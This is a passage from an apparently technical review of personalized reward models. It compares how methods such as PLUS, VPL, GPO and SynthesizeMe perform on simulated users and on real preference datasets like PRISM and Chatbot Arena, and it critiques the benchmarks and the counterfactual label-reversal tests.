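PLUS isn't among the eight methods, so the results don't settle the dispute about it. The two best methods work only for known users, because one needs a learned vector for each user ID and the other needs a trained model for each person. The method closest to in-context examples put the three most similar earlier comparisons into a general language model's prompt and never got above 51%. Dong and colleagues blame the limits of the 7-billion-parameter model.

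Averages also hide which users benefit. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The baseline correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, a separate model 71%, the vector per user ID 57% and GPO 81%. For another user, GPO correctly predicted only 46% and the baseline 82%. VPL's accuracy matched the baseline's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users, as expected if its vectors had collapsed.

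Training a reward model on simulated preferences can make it worse at judging safety and reasoning, and pairwise accuracy doesn't show this. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that already judged both well, and tested it again after training. On P-SOUPS, training a separate model for each user lowered the safety score from 92% to 82% and the reasoning score from 84% to 77%. They call this loss a "personalization tax", which is misleading because an unpersonalized model trained on the same choices fell further, to 70% and 58%. The damage seems to come from learning the simulated users' preferences at all, and personalization reduced it.

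### What two or four types of user can show

Simulating just two types of user is a good way to find failures. In a properly filtered P-2, every comparison in the history reveals the user's type, so one would be enough, and the method gets four. A method that stays at 50% here has failed to use even one yes-or-no fact from the history in its scoring. It would probably do no better with Mara, whose preferences are less clear-cut.

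Success shows much less, because the test users follow the same rules as the training users and a model only has to sort each person into a category it has already seen. A model trained on P-2 would have to treat Mara as someone who wants either helpfulness or honesty. Her wish for sources might make her look like an honesty user, but no number of further comparisons would teach the model that she also likes short answers.

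Such worlds also favor compact descriptions. The word "honesty" completely describes half the users in P-2, and so does a single number in a user vector. Raw examples can preserve exceptions like Mara's orchid choice, but that doesn't help on P-2, whose users have no exceptions. A win for PLUS over in-context examples on P-2 shows that the summarizer can find the one relevant fact, but not which form would do better when many facts are relevant.

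PersonalLLM comes closer to the variety of real users, because its simulated users can weight ten reward models in any proportion. Wang and colleagues' test includes 20 users not seen in training, but they report one combined accuracy for these and the 100 known users. Each group supplied half of the target pairs, so P-TTT's 61.3% accuracy could come from about 61% on both groups, or from 70% on known users and about 53% on new ones.

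## Tests on real people's recorded choices

A real person's choice may reflect a lasting preference, a passing mood or a misclick, unlike a simulated user's. Most of the evidence comes from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. In both, personalization usually changes accuracy by a few percentage points, and a model given no information about the user often predicts best.

### Where the choices come from

The Chatbot Arena collection that Ryan and colleagues used contains 33,000 conversations from 13,383 people, or about 2.5 per person. Many visitors come to test the chatbots, so a vote may show which answer solved a puzzle but reveal little about the voter's taste.

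PRISM covers fewer people in more depth. About 1,500 participants each held up to six conversations with some 20 language models. They chose their own topics, although some conversations had to concern values or a controversial issue. Participants scored the responses from 1 to 100, and researchers turn these scores into comparisons. Before the conversations, they also rated how much they cared about eight qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety. PRISM's closest equivalent to an oracle is a reward model that receives these ratings.

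Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from the two collections by filtering out pairs that seemed unsuitable for personalization:

| Pairs remaining after each filter | Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Questions on which reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
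| Pairs on which five LLM judges did not all agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The paper elsewhere gives the final number of PRISM users as 723, which is also the sum of its training, validation and test groups.

Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to keep only questions that people could disagree about, which removed requests such as sorting a list of numbers. Its labels matched 83% of those in a small hand-labeled test. For the last filter, five language models judged each pair in both orders. The researchers dropped only the pairs on which the models were unanimous, so a four-to-one split was enough to keep a pair, although they describe the remaining pairs as having high disagreement.

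They dropped pairs on which all five judges agreed, because one answer might be clearly better or the user might have chosen nonsense by accident or out of mischief. But a person who prefers an answer that all five judges reject may also have unusual taste, and personalization would help that person most. The filter also lowers LLM judges' accuracy, since it removes the pairs on which they are most reliable. One of the five, Llama 3.3 70B, is also a judge in the main experiment, and its accuracy there is a poor guide to how well it would predict ordinary choices.

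### Examples and personas for a frozen judge

Half of the users in PersonalRewardBench are held-out test users, 89 from Arena and 378 from PRISM. These are the accuracies of the frozen LLM judges, in percent, with the typical 95% interval for each row:

| Information about the user | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B | Interval, Arena / PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
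| None | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 | ±4.1 / ±1.2 |
| Age, gender, education and similar | – | – | – | 55.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 | – / ±1.2 |
| List of facts from each conversation | 52.3 | 58.1 | 57.6 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 54.2 | ±4.1 / ±1.2 |
| Examples alone | 53.2 | 55.1 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 54.9 | 57.8 | ±4.0 / ±1.2 |
| Persona alone | 50.9 | 57.4 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 53.8 | ±4.1 / ±1.3 |
| Persona and examples | 52.5 | 57.9 | 62.0 | 51.5 | 53.3 | 57.0 | ±4.0 / ±1.3 |
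| Persona, with the 70B model's instruction | 54.8 | 59.2 | – | 52.2 | 55.0 | – | ±4.1 / ±1.2 |
| Persona and examples, with the 70B model's instruction | 54.8 | 61.6 | – | 52.1 | 55.2 | – | ±4.1 / ±1.3 |

With the 70-billion-parameter judge, examples beat personas by 8.3 points on Arena and 3.9 on PRISM. The judge scored slightly lower with the persona alone than with no information about the person, and adding the persona to the examples did not improve its score on either dataset.

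With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the order reversed on Arena, where personas scored 57.4% and examples 55.1%, a difference well within the intervals. The instruction for writing the persona also seems to matter. When the 8-billion model used the instruction that Ryan and colleagues had optimized with the 70-billion model, its personas reached 59.2% on Arena. The same approach gave the larger model only 53.7%, and the results don't explain why. A larger model may follow a misleading persona more closely, or the Arena sample may be too small to rank these versions.

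The Arena intervals are probably too narrow. The published accuracies are consistent with 284 target pairs, each counted twice per judge, presumably once in each order. Two answers about the same pair are not independent, and neither are several choices by one person. The PRISM result for the 70-billion-parameter judge is more trustworthy because it is based on roughly 3,000 pairs.

SynthesizeMe's examples mostly include the model's reasoning, so they contain written guesses about the user's taste. If Mara's coffee comparison were among them, the judge would read both answers and a note such as "this person seems to want a quick answer with a source". The experiment therefore compares one general paragraph with a set of specific notes that have the evidence attached. It doesn't show that raw comparisons work better than summaries, because Ryan and colleagues didn't test the same comparisons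 without the notes.

SynthesizeMe states that its best configuration includes examples in all six columns of results, but its figures contradict this for the smallest judge, a 3-billion-parameter model. On PRISM, that judge's best SynthesizeMe configuration used a persona without examples, scoring 52.21% against 52.09% with both, and on Arena the two versions tied. The gap on PRISM is far too small to favor personas. The same judge reached 54.95% when given only demographic details, which suggests that it was too weak to learn much from anyone's history. Demographics lost this advantage with the larger models.

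A plain list of facts, modeled on ChatGPT's memory feature, is a useful check on SynthesizeMe's elaborate selection. A language model writes one to five observations after each conversation, without testing them against the user's choices. The list scored higher than the persona alone in five of the six columns, but it scored lower once the smaller models had the better instruction.

Stronger judges changed the results less than one might expect. Ryan and colleagues ran the full method on seven other models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, and accuracy was higher than without user information in 12 of 14 tests. On PRISM the gains were between 0.5 and 2.8 points, and no model got above 59%. On Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.1% without user information to 66.4% with it. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google tuned its recent models on the public Arena data, which would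 make that baseline unfairly strong. This cannot fully explain the small gains, since user information raised the same model's accuracy on PRISM only from 56.5% to 57.8%.

A judge can also use a persona and examples that a different model selected. GPT-4o-mini benefited even from prompts made by the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The size of the judge matters more than the size of the model that prepared the prompts.

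### The unpersonalized model that beats them

Ryan and colleagues also trained reward models on the same benchmark. GPO, VPL and PAL represent the user with embeddings or weights. The other rows start from an ordinary unpersonalized reward model:

| Trained model | Arena 3B | Arena 8B | Arena 70B | PRISM 3B | PRISM 8B | PRISM 70B | Interval, Arena / PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 53.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 55.3 | 56.5 | 55.7 | ±4.1 / ±1.2 |
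| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | – | 58.3 | 58.2 | – | ±5.8 / ±1.8 |
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | – | 56.8 | 54.2 | – | ±5.7 / ±1.7 |
| Unpersonalized baseline | 69.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 | ±5.3 / ±1.7 |
| Same, with persona | 69.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 | ±5.4 / ±1.7 |
| Same, with persona and examples | 66.6 | 69.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 | ±5.4 / ±1.7 |

On PRISM, VPL with a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter judge with examples, 58.3% against 57.8%. Learned vectors can therefore be competitive on real choices. But the unpersonalized baseline outperformed GPO, VPL, PAL and all the Llama judges on both datasets and at every size tested.

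The comparison favors the baseline that ignores the user. This baseline doesn't need a history for each user, so it could learn from the unfiltered collections, which have 43,532 training entries from PRISM and 23,025 from Arena. The filtered benchmark has 16,705 PRISM pairs and 1,338 Arena pairs in total, and only some of these belong to training users. The baseline's training data also included the test users' earlier choices, without identifying who made them. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of ignoring the user from the effect of having much more data.

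The last two rows are a better test of personalization because all three models learned from the same collections. Adding a persona changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points, and adding both a persona and examples changed it by between −2.5 and +1.4. All of these differences are within the intervals. Many training users had too few comparisons for a persona, so 41% of the PRISM entries and 82% of the Arena entries had none, and the models had less opportunity to learn to use one. Even so, a summary seems to add little once a reward model has been trained on many choices from the same source.

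### PLUS on people it knows and people it doesn't

Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on PRISM with about 1,000 participants and 20,000 training examples. They left out people who had skipped the survey or stopped before their sixth conversation. The reward models had 0.5 billion parameters, and each personalized method that used past conversations received three earlier comparisons per user. The unpersonalized model had no larger collection of data to learn from, unlike the baseline in Ryan and colleagues' experiment.

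One test predicted choices in new conversations by users from the training data. The other used 308 people who were absent from it:

| Method | Known users, new conversations | Held-out users |
|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized baseline | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| DPL (also unpersonalized) | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| In-context examples | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Untrained summarizer | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS | 62.9 | 59.7 |
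| User's own survey ratings | 62.6 | 62.3 |

DPL, or distributional preference learning, predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score, but it doesn't know who is choosing.

For known users, PLUS scored highest, 3.1 points above the baseline but only 1.1 points above DPL. The in-context model and VPL barely improved on the baseline and did worse than DPL, so changing the unpersonalized model helped more than either of them. The survey ratings were no better than the PLUS summaries, but this is only weak evidence for the summaries, because many participants rated nearly everything as very important, and such ratings can't help much to choose between two answers.

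For held-out users, both unpersonalized models beat all the personalized ones, and PLUS went from 3.1 points above the baseline to 3.2 points below it. Nam and colleagues give no intervals for these figures. With a test of about 1,000 pairs, each accuracy would have a margin of error of about three points, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The overall pattern, with every personalized version below both unpersonalized models, is less likely to be due to chance. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on new PRISM users, VPL trailed the unpersonalized baseline by 3.4 and 6.1 points, close to the 3.8 points here. More data for the baseline can't be the only reason for that gap.

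To explain the result, Nam and colleagues argue that the unpersonalized models do well by predicting what the majority prefers, and that PRISM is too small for a personalized model to learn how a thousand very different people vary. The first point explains why the unpersonalized models succeed but not why the personalized ones fail, since those models could also learn the majority's taste. The second point is more convincing if the models overfit. Someone's earlier comparisons can reveal who they are, so a model may learn what each training user likes without learning how to infer a stranger's tastes. It would then treat the stranger like a training user with a similar history.

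The results for the two summarizers fit this account. Training the summarizer raised accuracy by 1.6 points for known users but lowered it by 2.6 points for held-out users. In simulated tests with two or four types of user, every new person resembles hundreds of people from training, so the same procedure is unlikely to fail in this way. Real people resemble each other much less closely. These differences could still be partly noise, and Nam and colleagues didn't compare training accuracy with test accuracy on PRISM, a comparison that would show how much the models had memorized.

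The held-out users also seem to have been easier to predict, since the unpersonalized baseline scored three points higher on them than on people from its own training data. Comparing PLUS's 62.9% and 59.7% directly would therefore understate the problem. Comparing PLUS with the baseline is more informative.

### The same summaries in stronger judges

A weak reward model might fail to use a good summary. To see whether a better reader could, Nam and colleagues gave the PLUS summaries to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and asked them to predict PRISM participants' choices. The accuracies below are in percent:

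| Target pairs | GPT-4o, no summary | GPT-4o, summary | GPT-4.1, no summary | GPT-4.1, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known users, conversations about values (277) | 65.7 | 77.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Known users, controversial topics (307) | 52.2 | 73.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| New users (308) | 65.9 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

GPT-4o predicted people's choices much better with a summary of the person, especially on controversial topics, where it had been close to guessing. A summary improved GPT-4.1's predictions by about three points for known users but didn't help with new users. With no information about the person, GPT-4.1 still predicted new users' choices better than GPT-4o did with a summary.

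Many of the summaries mention detailed explanations, balance and several perspectives, which most PRISM participants probably like. Such a summary could help GPT-4o predict what people in general prefer, and GPT-4.1 may already have been better at this. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it instructed the judge to decide based on what it knew about the user even when it had no summary and therefore no information about them. A generic summary of the average participant would have been a useful control, because it could separate the effect of describing people in general from the effect of describing the individual.

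The unaided judges' accuracy also shows why results from different benchmarks are hard to compare. GPT-4.1 predicted 74% of new PRISM users' choices unaided, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 57% on the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench. The models are unlikely to differ by that much. For PersonalRewardBench, Ryan and colleagues removed the pairs on which their judges agreed. They kept comparisons between any two responses whose scores differed enough, including pairs in which the participant had chosen neither response. How researchers select the pairs can affect accuracy far more than whether the model receives a summary, a vector or examples.

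Nam and colleagues offer other evidence that PLUS is useful for new users. GPT-4o's answers written with a PLUS summary in the prompt won 72% of comparisons against its ordinary answers. But the comparisons were judged by the reward model that takes the survey ratings as input, which correctly predicted only 62.3% of held-out users' real choices. No participant read the new answers. The win rate shows that the summaries changed the answers in ways that raised this reward model's scores, which is weaker evidence than an accurate prediction of someone's choice.

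### Real questions, written answers

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test in which two responses differ only in how well they fit one person's preferences. They started with 2,830 questions that real people had asked about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came with the person's earlier questions and a rubric listing the points that person wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. The benchmark labels the first response "chosen", but the people themselves did not choose between the two, so it contains their needs and not their choices.

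Five annotators rated the responses on a scale from 1 to 5. On the personal rubric, the chosen responses averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and the rejected ones between 1.4 and 1.5. The rejected responses were good, but they also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness and 0.3 to 0.5 lower on relevance. The ratings therefore support a slightly weaker claim than Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the responses differ only in how well they suit the person.

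This may be one reason why models without any user information did well. Averaged over the three subjects, Gemini 3 Flash reached 74.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 70.5% and GPT-5.1 reached 67.7%. An older reward model with 7 billion parameters reached 70.9%, so newer and larger general models had no reliable advantage. Gemini's lead is hard to interpret because it had written both responses. When it also received the true rubric, it got between 97.8% and 99.1% right. Those scores are a ceiling for this benchmark, but they don't estimate how predictable people are, because Gemini had written the responses to match or miss that rubric.

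Most people's needs also overlap with ordinary good advice. If someone asks about a conflict at work and their rubric includes talking to the supervisor, a model can pick the answer with that suggestion without any information about them.

Ma and colleagues then tested whether a written persona helps. They trained reward models on the Arena part of PersonalRewardBench, and Qwen3.5-9B wrote a persona from each Arena user's earlier questions. The table gives the unweighted average accuracy over the three subjects:

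| Method | 3B, no persona | 3B, persona | 8B, no persona | 8B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| SynthesizeMe version | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |
| GPO version | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| VPL version | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| PAL version | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |

The persona helped four of the five methods with the 8-billion-parameter model, but only two with the 3-billion-parameter one. The best result in the table comes from a small model without a persona. The larger Bradley-Terry model did 11 points worse than the smaller one, so the training may have been unstable. If so, the persona's improvement of a poorly trained model isn't strong evidence that personas help.

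The table also doesn't rank the original methods. The benchmark has one question per person and no earlier comparisons, so Ma and colleagues had to rebuild each method to use a profile instead of a history of choices. The SynthesizeMe version, for instance, adds an embedding of the persona to a trained reward model and leaves out the selected examples. The label "No persona" is also imprecise for the first two rows. Ma and colleagues' account of the training suggests that those models still received some profile information and that the persona was an addition to it.

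Another experiment with the same questions bears more directly on the choice between raw text and a summary. When Ma and colleagues put the person's earlier questions into the prompt of existing reward models, accuracy fell. They then trained a language model to take those questions along with the new one and describe what the person probably wanted from an answer. With this description in the prompt, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the result without a profile. The reward models had not been trained on raw histories, which puts that format at a disadvantage, but a developer who uses an existing reward model unchanged would face the same problem. Unlike a persona, the inferred text is specific to the new question. For Mara's question about reheating rice, it might list safe storage times and an official source, and leave out everything about orchids.

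It is less certain that higher accuracy on either benchmark leads to better responses. Ma and colleagues had six reward models each pick the best of 16 candidate responses, and a language model graded the picks against the rubrics. The rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and the quality of their picks was 0.26 for Personalized RewardBench and 0.09 for each part of PersonalRewardBench. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on Personalized RewardBench made the second-best picks.

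### Product reviews and overlapping words

A comparison from September 2026 includes more of the vector methods than any of the tests above. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, used XRec, a collection of Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews in which the task is to explain why a product or place suits a particular person. A language model wrote 64 candidate explanations for each case, and each method picked one. The score, called ROUGE-L, measures how many words the pick shares with the person's own text in the same order. It runs from 0 to 1:

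| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| New ranking model, without preference labels | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| LLM judge without a persona | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.138 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

No user in this test chose between two explanations. Even in the users' histories, the "chosen" text was the candidate that shared more words with the person's review, though a reader may well prefer an explanation that uses none of their own words. The trained methods learned from many of these word-overlap labels. SynthesizeMe's frozen judge received them only through a persona and otherwise predicted what the person would like, so its low score mostly reflects a different goal.

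Even the ranking of the vector methods is weak evidence of how well they represent individuals. When Ma and colleagues gave each user another person's fitted weights or examples, no trained method's score changed by more than 0.0008. The language model had already read the user's profile when it wrote the 64 candidates, which left little personalization for the methods to add.

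## Tests that alter the user's history or the topic

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a model predicts correctly, but not what its predictions depend on. A model may predict Mara's choice about reheating rice without using her earlier choices, either because most people prefer the same answer or because the questions in her history suggest what kind of person she is. To test whether her earlier choices matter, researchers can change them, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes.

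Accuracy can be a misleading measure of personalization. On Pets, Kim and Kim found that VPL with an 8-billion-parameter model predicted 75.3% of choices, against 60.7% for the unpersonalized baseline, but a VPL encoder of this size failed their swap test on the same dataset. If both results describe the same training runs, the gain of about 15 points can't have come from the users' choices. VPL may have learned the shared preferences better than the baseline did, since the two types of user in Poddar and colleagues' design agree on the best and worst animals.

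### Reversing the labels

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a similar test that counts changed predictions. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some or all of a simulated user's four comparisons, but left the text of the responses and the target pair unchanged.

Swapping labels does not always reverse the correct answer. If the two types of user in P-2 disagree on every comparison, swapping one label out of four creates a history that neither type would produce, while swapping all four produces the other type's history. On P-4, different types can agree on some comparisons, so swapping only a few labels may be enough to turn a helpfulness user's history into a truthfulness user's. Wang and colleagues therefore kept an altered history only if at least one simulated user could have made those choices and every such user would pick the other response in the target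 pair.

The flip rate is the share of these altered histories for which the model switches its prediction. Wang and colleagues calculated it only for target pairs that the model had predicted correctly with the original history, and gave each pair equal weight. If a pair had three valid alterations and the model switched after one of them, that pair's flip rate was one third. A model that ignored the labels would score 0%, one that always followed them would score 100%, and one that chose at random each time would score about 50%.

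Averaged over three datasets and two base models, in-context models had a flip rate of 14.05%, meaning they kept about 86% of their correct predictions when the history described a user who would have chosen the other response. P-TTT, which writes the comparisons into the model's weights, had a flip rate of 77.81%.

P-TTT scores high partly because of its design, in which reversing every label reverses the effect of the history in a single layer. The flip rate still shows that this effect is often large enough to decide the prediction. However, Wang and colleagues don't report a control that alters the history without changing the correct answer. Such a control would show how many predictions switch merely because the input is different.

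On P-2, accuracy already suggests the result for in-context models. The histories of both types of user come from the same pool of comparisons, so only the labels distinguish them. A model that followed the labels in 6.7% of cases and guessed in the rest would be right 53.3% of the time, which is the accuracy of the in-context model with 0.5 billion parameters. About one in eight of its correct predictions would come from following the labels. The measured flip rate for the 0.5-billion-parameter model was 6.8%, which is lower than one in eight.

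The test is more informative on P-4, where a model can predict many choices without personalization. The same small model reached 60.5% there, compared with 58.4% for the unpersonalized baseline. The flip rate was 20.8%, so most of the in-context model's correct predictions did not depend on the labels.

### Using the history without the choices

A low flip rate could mean that a model ignores the whole history. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared training accuracy with and without the four comparisons on P-2:

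| Model | Training accuracy, no history | Training accuracy, history | Test accuracy, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5B | 48.4 | 97.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama, 1B | 49.6 | 99.8 | 51.9 |

The models therefore used the history in training. A test that only deleted the history and measured training accuracy would have shown a drop of about 50 points, which might have suggested that the models were good at personalization.

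Wang and colleagues blame shortcuts, but they measured the flip rate on test pairs and the near-perfect accuracy on training pairs. Reversing the labels in the training histories would test their explanation more directly. The predictions would stay the same if the models recalled answers from the questions alone, but many would change if the models had memorized the labeled comparisons.

In both training and testing, Wang and colleagues instructed the 0.5-billion-parameter model to rely on the labels, but this did not solve the problem. The flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on P-2 but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on P-4, and accuracy also rose on P-2 and fell on P-4. The instruction is therefore not an easy fix for this small model, but other layouts or wordings could still work better.

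These experiments cover only models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, histories of four comparisons, and simulated users. Larger models may connect labels with responses more reliably. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* describes another synthetic test, in which either response can be correct depending on the user's feedback history. Language models without fine-tuning used this feedback poorly, while fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better. Wang and colleagues also trained their models, so training alone is not always enough, but it may work better with a larger model or different data.

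### Swaps and wrong labels for user vectors

Kim and Kim's swap test measures how far the encoder's output moves, not whether predictions change. The vector could move a long way without affecting predictions if the reward model ignored it. Their other test, which replaces the vector with random noise, does measure the effect on predictions. But noise removes the information about the user instead of reversing it, so this test can't show whether the model would predict opposite choices for Mara and anti-Mara.

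Kim and Kim do define an error for this:

swap error = P(A over B | Mara) − P(B over A | anti-Mara)

If a model gives Mara an 80% chance of choosing the short answer and anti-Mara a 70% chance of choosing the long one, the swap error is 0.1. Kim and Kim prove, under several assumptions, that the upper bound on the size of this error is lower for SPL than for a version with an ordinary flow. Their experiments report accuracy and active units rather than the swap error.

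They also studied wrong labels, which real users produce when they misclick. On P-4, they reversed a random 25% of the choices. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SPL's accuracy fell only from 61.6% to 61.4%. VPL's accuracy stayed at 57.0% because its vectors had already collapsed, so its predictions didn't depend on the labels, correct or not. Stable accuracy is therefore a strength only in a model that beats the unpersonalized baseline (57.1% without the wrong labels), as SPL does.

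A good model's predictions should change little when a few labels are wrong, but they should shift when most of the labels change. SPL could use up to eight comparisons per user. If each of eight labels has an independent 25% chance of being wrong, about 89% of histories still contain more correct labels than wrong ones. Mara's history has only four comparisons, so it would give a model much less protection against wrong labels.

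### From cats and dogs to birds and rabbits

Changing the topic tests whether a model has learned to read histories in general or only the histories it saw in training. Nam and colleagues trained each method on users who preferred cats or dogs, then tested it on 200 pairs from users who preferred birds or rabbits. Each history contained three comparisons. The accuracies are in percent, and the last column gives the 95% interval for the new animals over three training runs:

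| Method | Cats and dogs | Birds and rabbits | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalized baseline | 44.2 | 49.5 | ±6.5 |
| VPL | 100 | 44.8 | ±10.0 |
| In-context examples | 100 | 72.5 | ±7.8 |
| Untrained summarizer | 96.2 | 85.8 | ±10.0 |
| PLUS (trained summarizer) | 99.8 | 93.7 | ±10.0 |
| Oracle | 100 | 100 | ±0 |

With only three runs, the intervals are wide, and the one for PLUS extends past 100%. PLUS's 21-point lead over in-context examples is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 8-point lead over the untrained summarizer is less certain, so these results support using a summary more strongly than they support training the summarizer.

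VPL fails because its vector had to represent only one difference between users in training. Suppose the encoder learns to output +1 for people who like cats and −1 for people who like dogs, and the reward model learns to raise the scores of cat statements when the number is positive. The encoder will also output a number for a history about birds and rabbits, but the reward model has not learned how that number relates to a preference between them. Its predictions are then no better than chance, which is consistent with VPL's interval including 50%.

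A written summary can include the phrase "prefers birds to rabbits" even if no summary in training mentioned either animal. Both language models learned these words before they were trained on any preference data. The reward model only needs to give higher scores to statements about whichever animal the user likes according to the summary, and this general rule works as well for birds as for cats.

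In-context examples contain the same words, so the advantage of text doesn't explain why they did worse than summaries. Nam and colleagues argue that long histories make learning harder and leave the model more sensitive to the topic. Model size may also have contributed. The in-context model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had to find the preference and score the response at once. The other reward model only had to score the response, because a summarizer with 3 billion parameters had already found the preference. An in-context model with 3 billion parameters would make a fairer comparison.

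The result for VPL may also not apply to every learned representation. P-TTT raises the score of a new response when it resembles the ones the user chose. This could work for birds without training on them. Wang and colleagues did not include Pets in their tests. Training VPL on dozens of animals might also teach it a more general distinction.

The histories in this test were also about birds and rabbits, so the test shows whether a way of reading histories carries over to a new topic, not whether a person's taste does. To test whether Mara's taste carries over, one would give the model her four comparisons about coffee, colds, Rome and orchids and have it predict her choice between two wedding toasts. Success with simulated animal lovers also doesn't guarantee success with real new users, since PLUS did worse than the unpersonalized baseline on held-out PRISM users.

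### Leaving out the rejected responses

Nam and colleagues also trained models on histories that contained only the chosen responses, presented as ordinary past conversations:

| Method | P-2, full comparisons | P-2, chosen only | P-4, full comparisons | P-4, chosen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | 59.6 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| PLUS | 69.4 | 68.3 | 61.8 | 62.5 |

With 2,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so none of these changes is clear. PLUS kept nearly all of its advantage. Nam and colleagues did not run VPL because it needs both responses.

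Unlike the label reversal, this experiment used new models, so it shows how much a model can learn from chosen responses alone, but not whether the original models used the rejected ones. The users' choices still determined what was in the history. A useful control would include one of the two responses at random. Accuracy should then fall to about the level of the unpersonalized baseline, because nothing in the history would depend on the user's preferences.

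### The missing tests

Taken together, these experiments leave several gaps:

| Change | Written summary | In-context examples | Learned vector or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels reversed, changed predictions counted | Not tested | Tested | P-TTT only |
| Labels reversed, change in the representation measured | Not tested | Not applicable | VPL |
| A quarter of the labels wrong | Not tested | Not tested | VPL and SPL |
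| New animals | Tested | Tested | VPL only |
| Rejected responses removed | Tested | Tested | Not tested |

PLUS did best with the new animals, but none of these papers reverses the labels in its histories. Such a test would be easy to interpret because the summary is readable. If Mara's labels were reversed, the new summary should describe someone who likes long answers without sources. If it did but the prediction didn't change, the reward model would be at fault. Researchers could also edit the summary by hand to test the reward model separately.

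Reversing labels is harder with real people, because nobody knows what someone with the opposite of Mara's preferences would choose. That person might still prefer the safer advice about reheating rice. Wang and colleagues could filter their altered histories only because they knew each simulated user's rule. With real data, researchers can keep Mara's actual choice as the correct answer and measure how much accuracy drops when the model receives a reversed history or another person's. Ma, Zhang and Zhao swapped users in this way on product reviews and found almost no effect, but their task left little to personalize. The same swap on PRISM would show how much of each method's accuracy depends on having the right person's history.

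## How accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

Most of the experiments so far gave each method about three or four comparisons per user. Someone like Mara adds to her history over time, so it also matters how quickly predictions improve as it grows, and which form of z predicts best from a short history.

### Why a compressed history can still help

The argument that raw comparisons lose no information has a precise form. Let H be Mara's history, z a summary or vector that a program computes from it, and Y her next choice. For a predictor that already has H, z adds nothing:

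P(Y | H, z) = P(Y | H)

An ideal predictor, one that calculates this probability correctly, is therefore at least as accurate with H as with z alone. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, and holds however good the summarizer is.

To calculate the probability correctly, an ideal predictor would know how tastes vary across the population and find the relevant evidence in thousands of words of responses. Real reward models do both imperfectly, and compression can help. A trained summarizer or encoder has learned from other users which differences matter, so z can bring in knowledge that the reward model lacks. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because that knowledge is about people in general and an ideal predictor would already have it. Compression also removes distracting detail. For example, a summary that left out the questions in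 the history would make it harder for a model to use them as a shortcut.

### An example with two types of user

Suppose there are two equally common types of user, who prefer opposite responses in every pair. Each user chooses their type's preferred response 80% of the time. The predictor guesses that the user belongs to whichever type fits more of their observed choices, then predicts that they will choose that type's preferred response.

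If q is the probability that the guess about the type is right, the expected accuracy on the next choice is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

After one comparison, q is 0.8 and the accuracy is 68.0%. After three comparisons, the guessed type is right if at least two of them fit the user's true type, so q = 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 and the accuracy is 73.8%. After five, it is 76.5%. Accuracy can never exceed 80%, because even a predictor that knows the type can't tell when the user will go against it.

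Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The first comparison adds 18 percentage points, the next two add a combined 5.8, and the two after that add 2.8. Adding only a second comparison doesn't improve accuracy, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie.

A vector with a single entry can summarize someone's choices here without losing any relevant information. The entry is the number of choices that fit the first type minus the number that fit the second. If three of four choices fit the first type, the entry is two and the odds in favor of that type are 16 to 1, whatever the responses were about.

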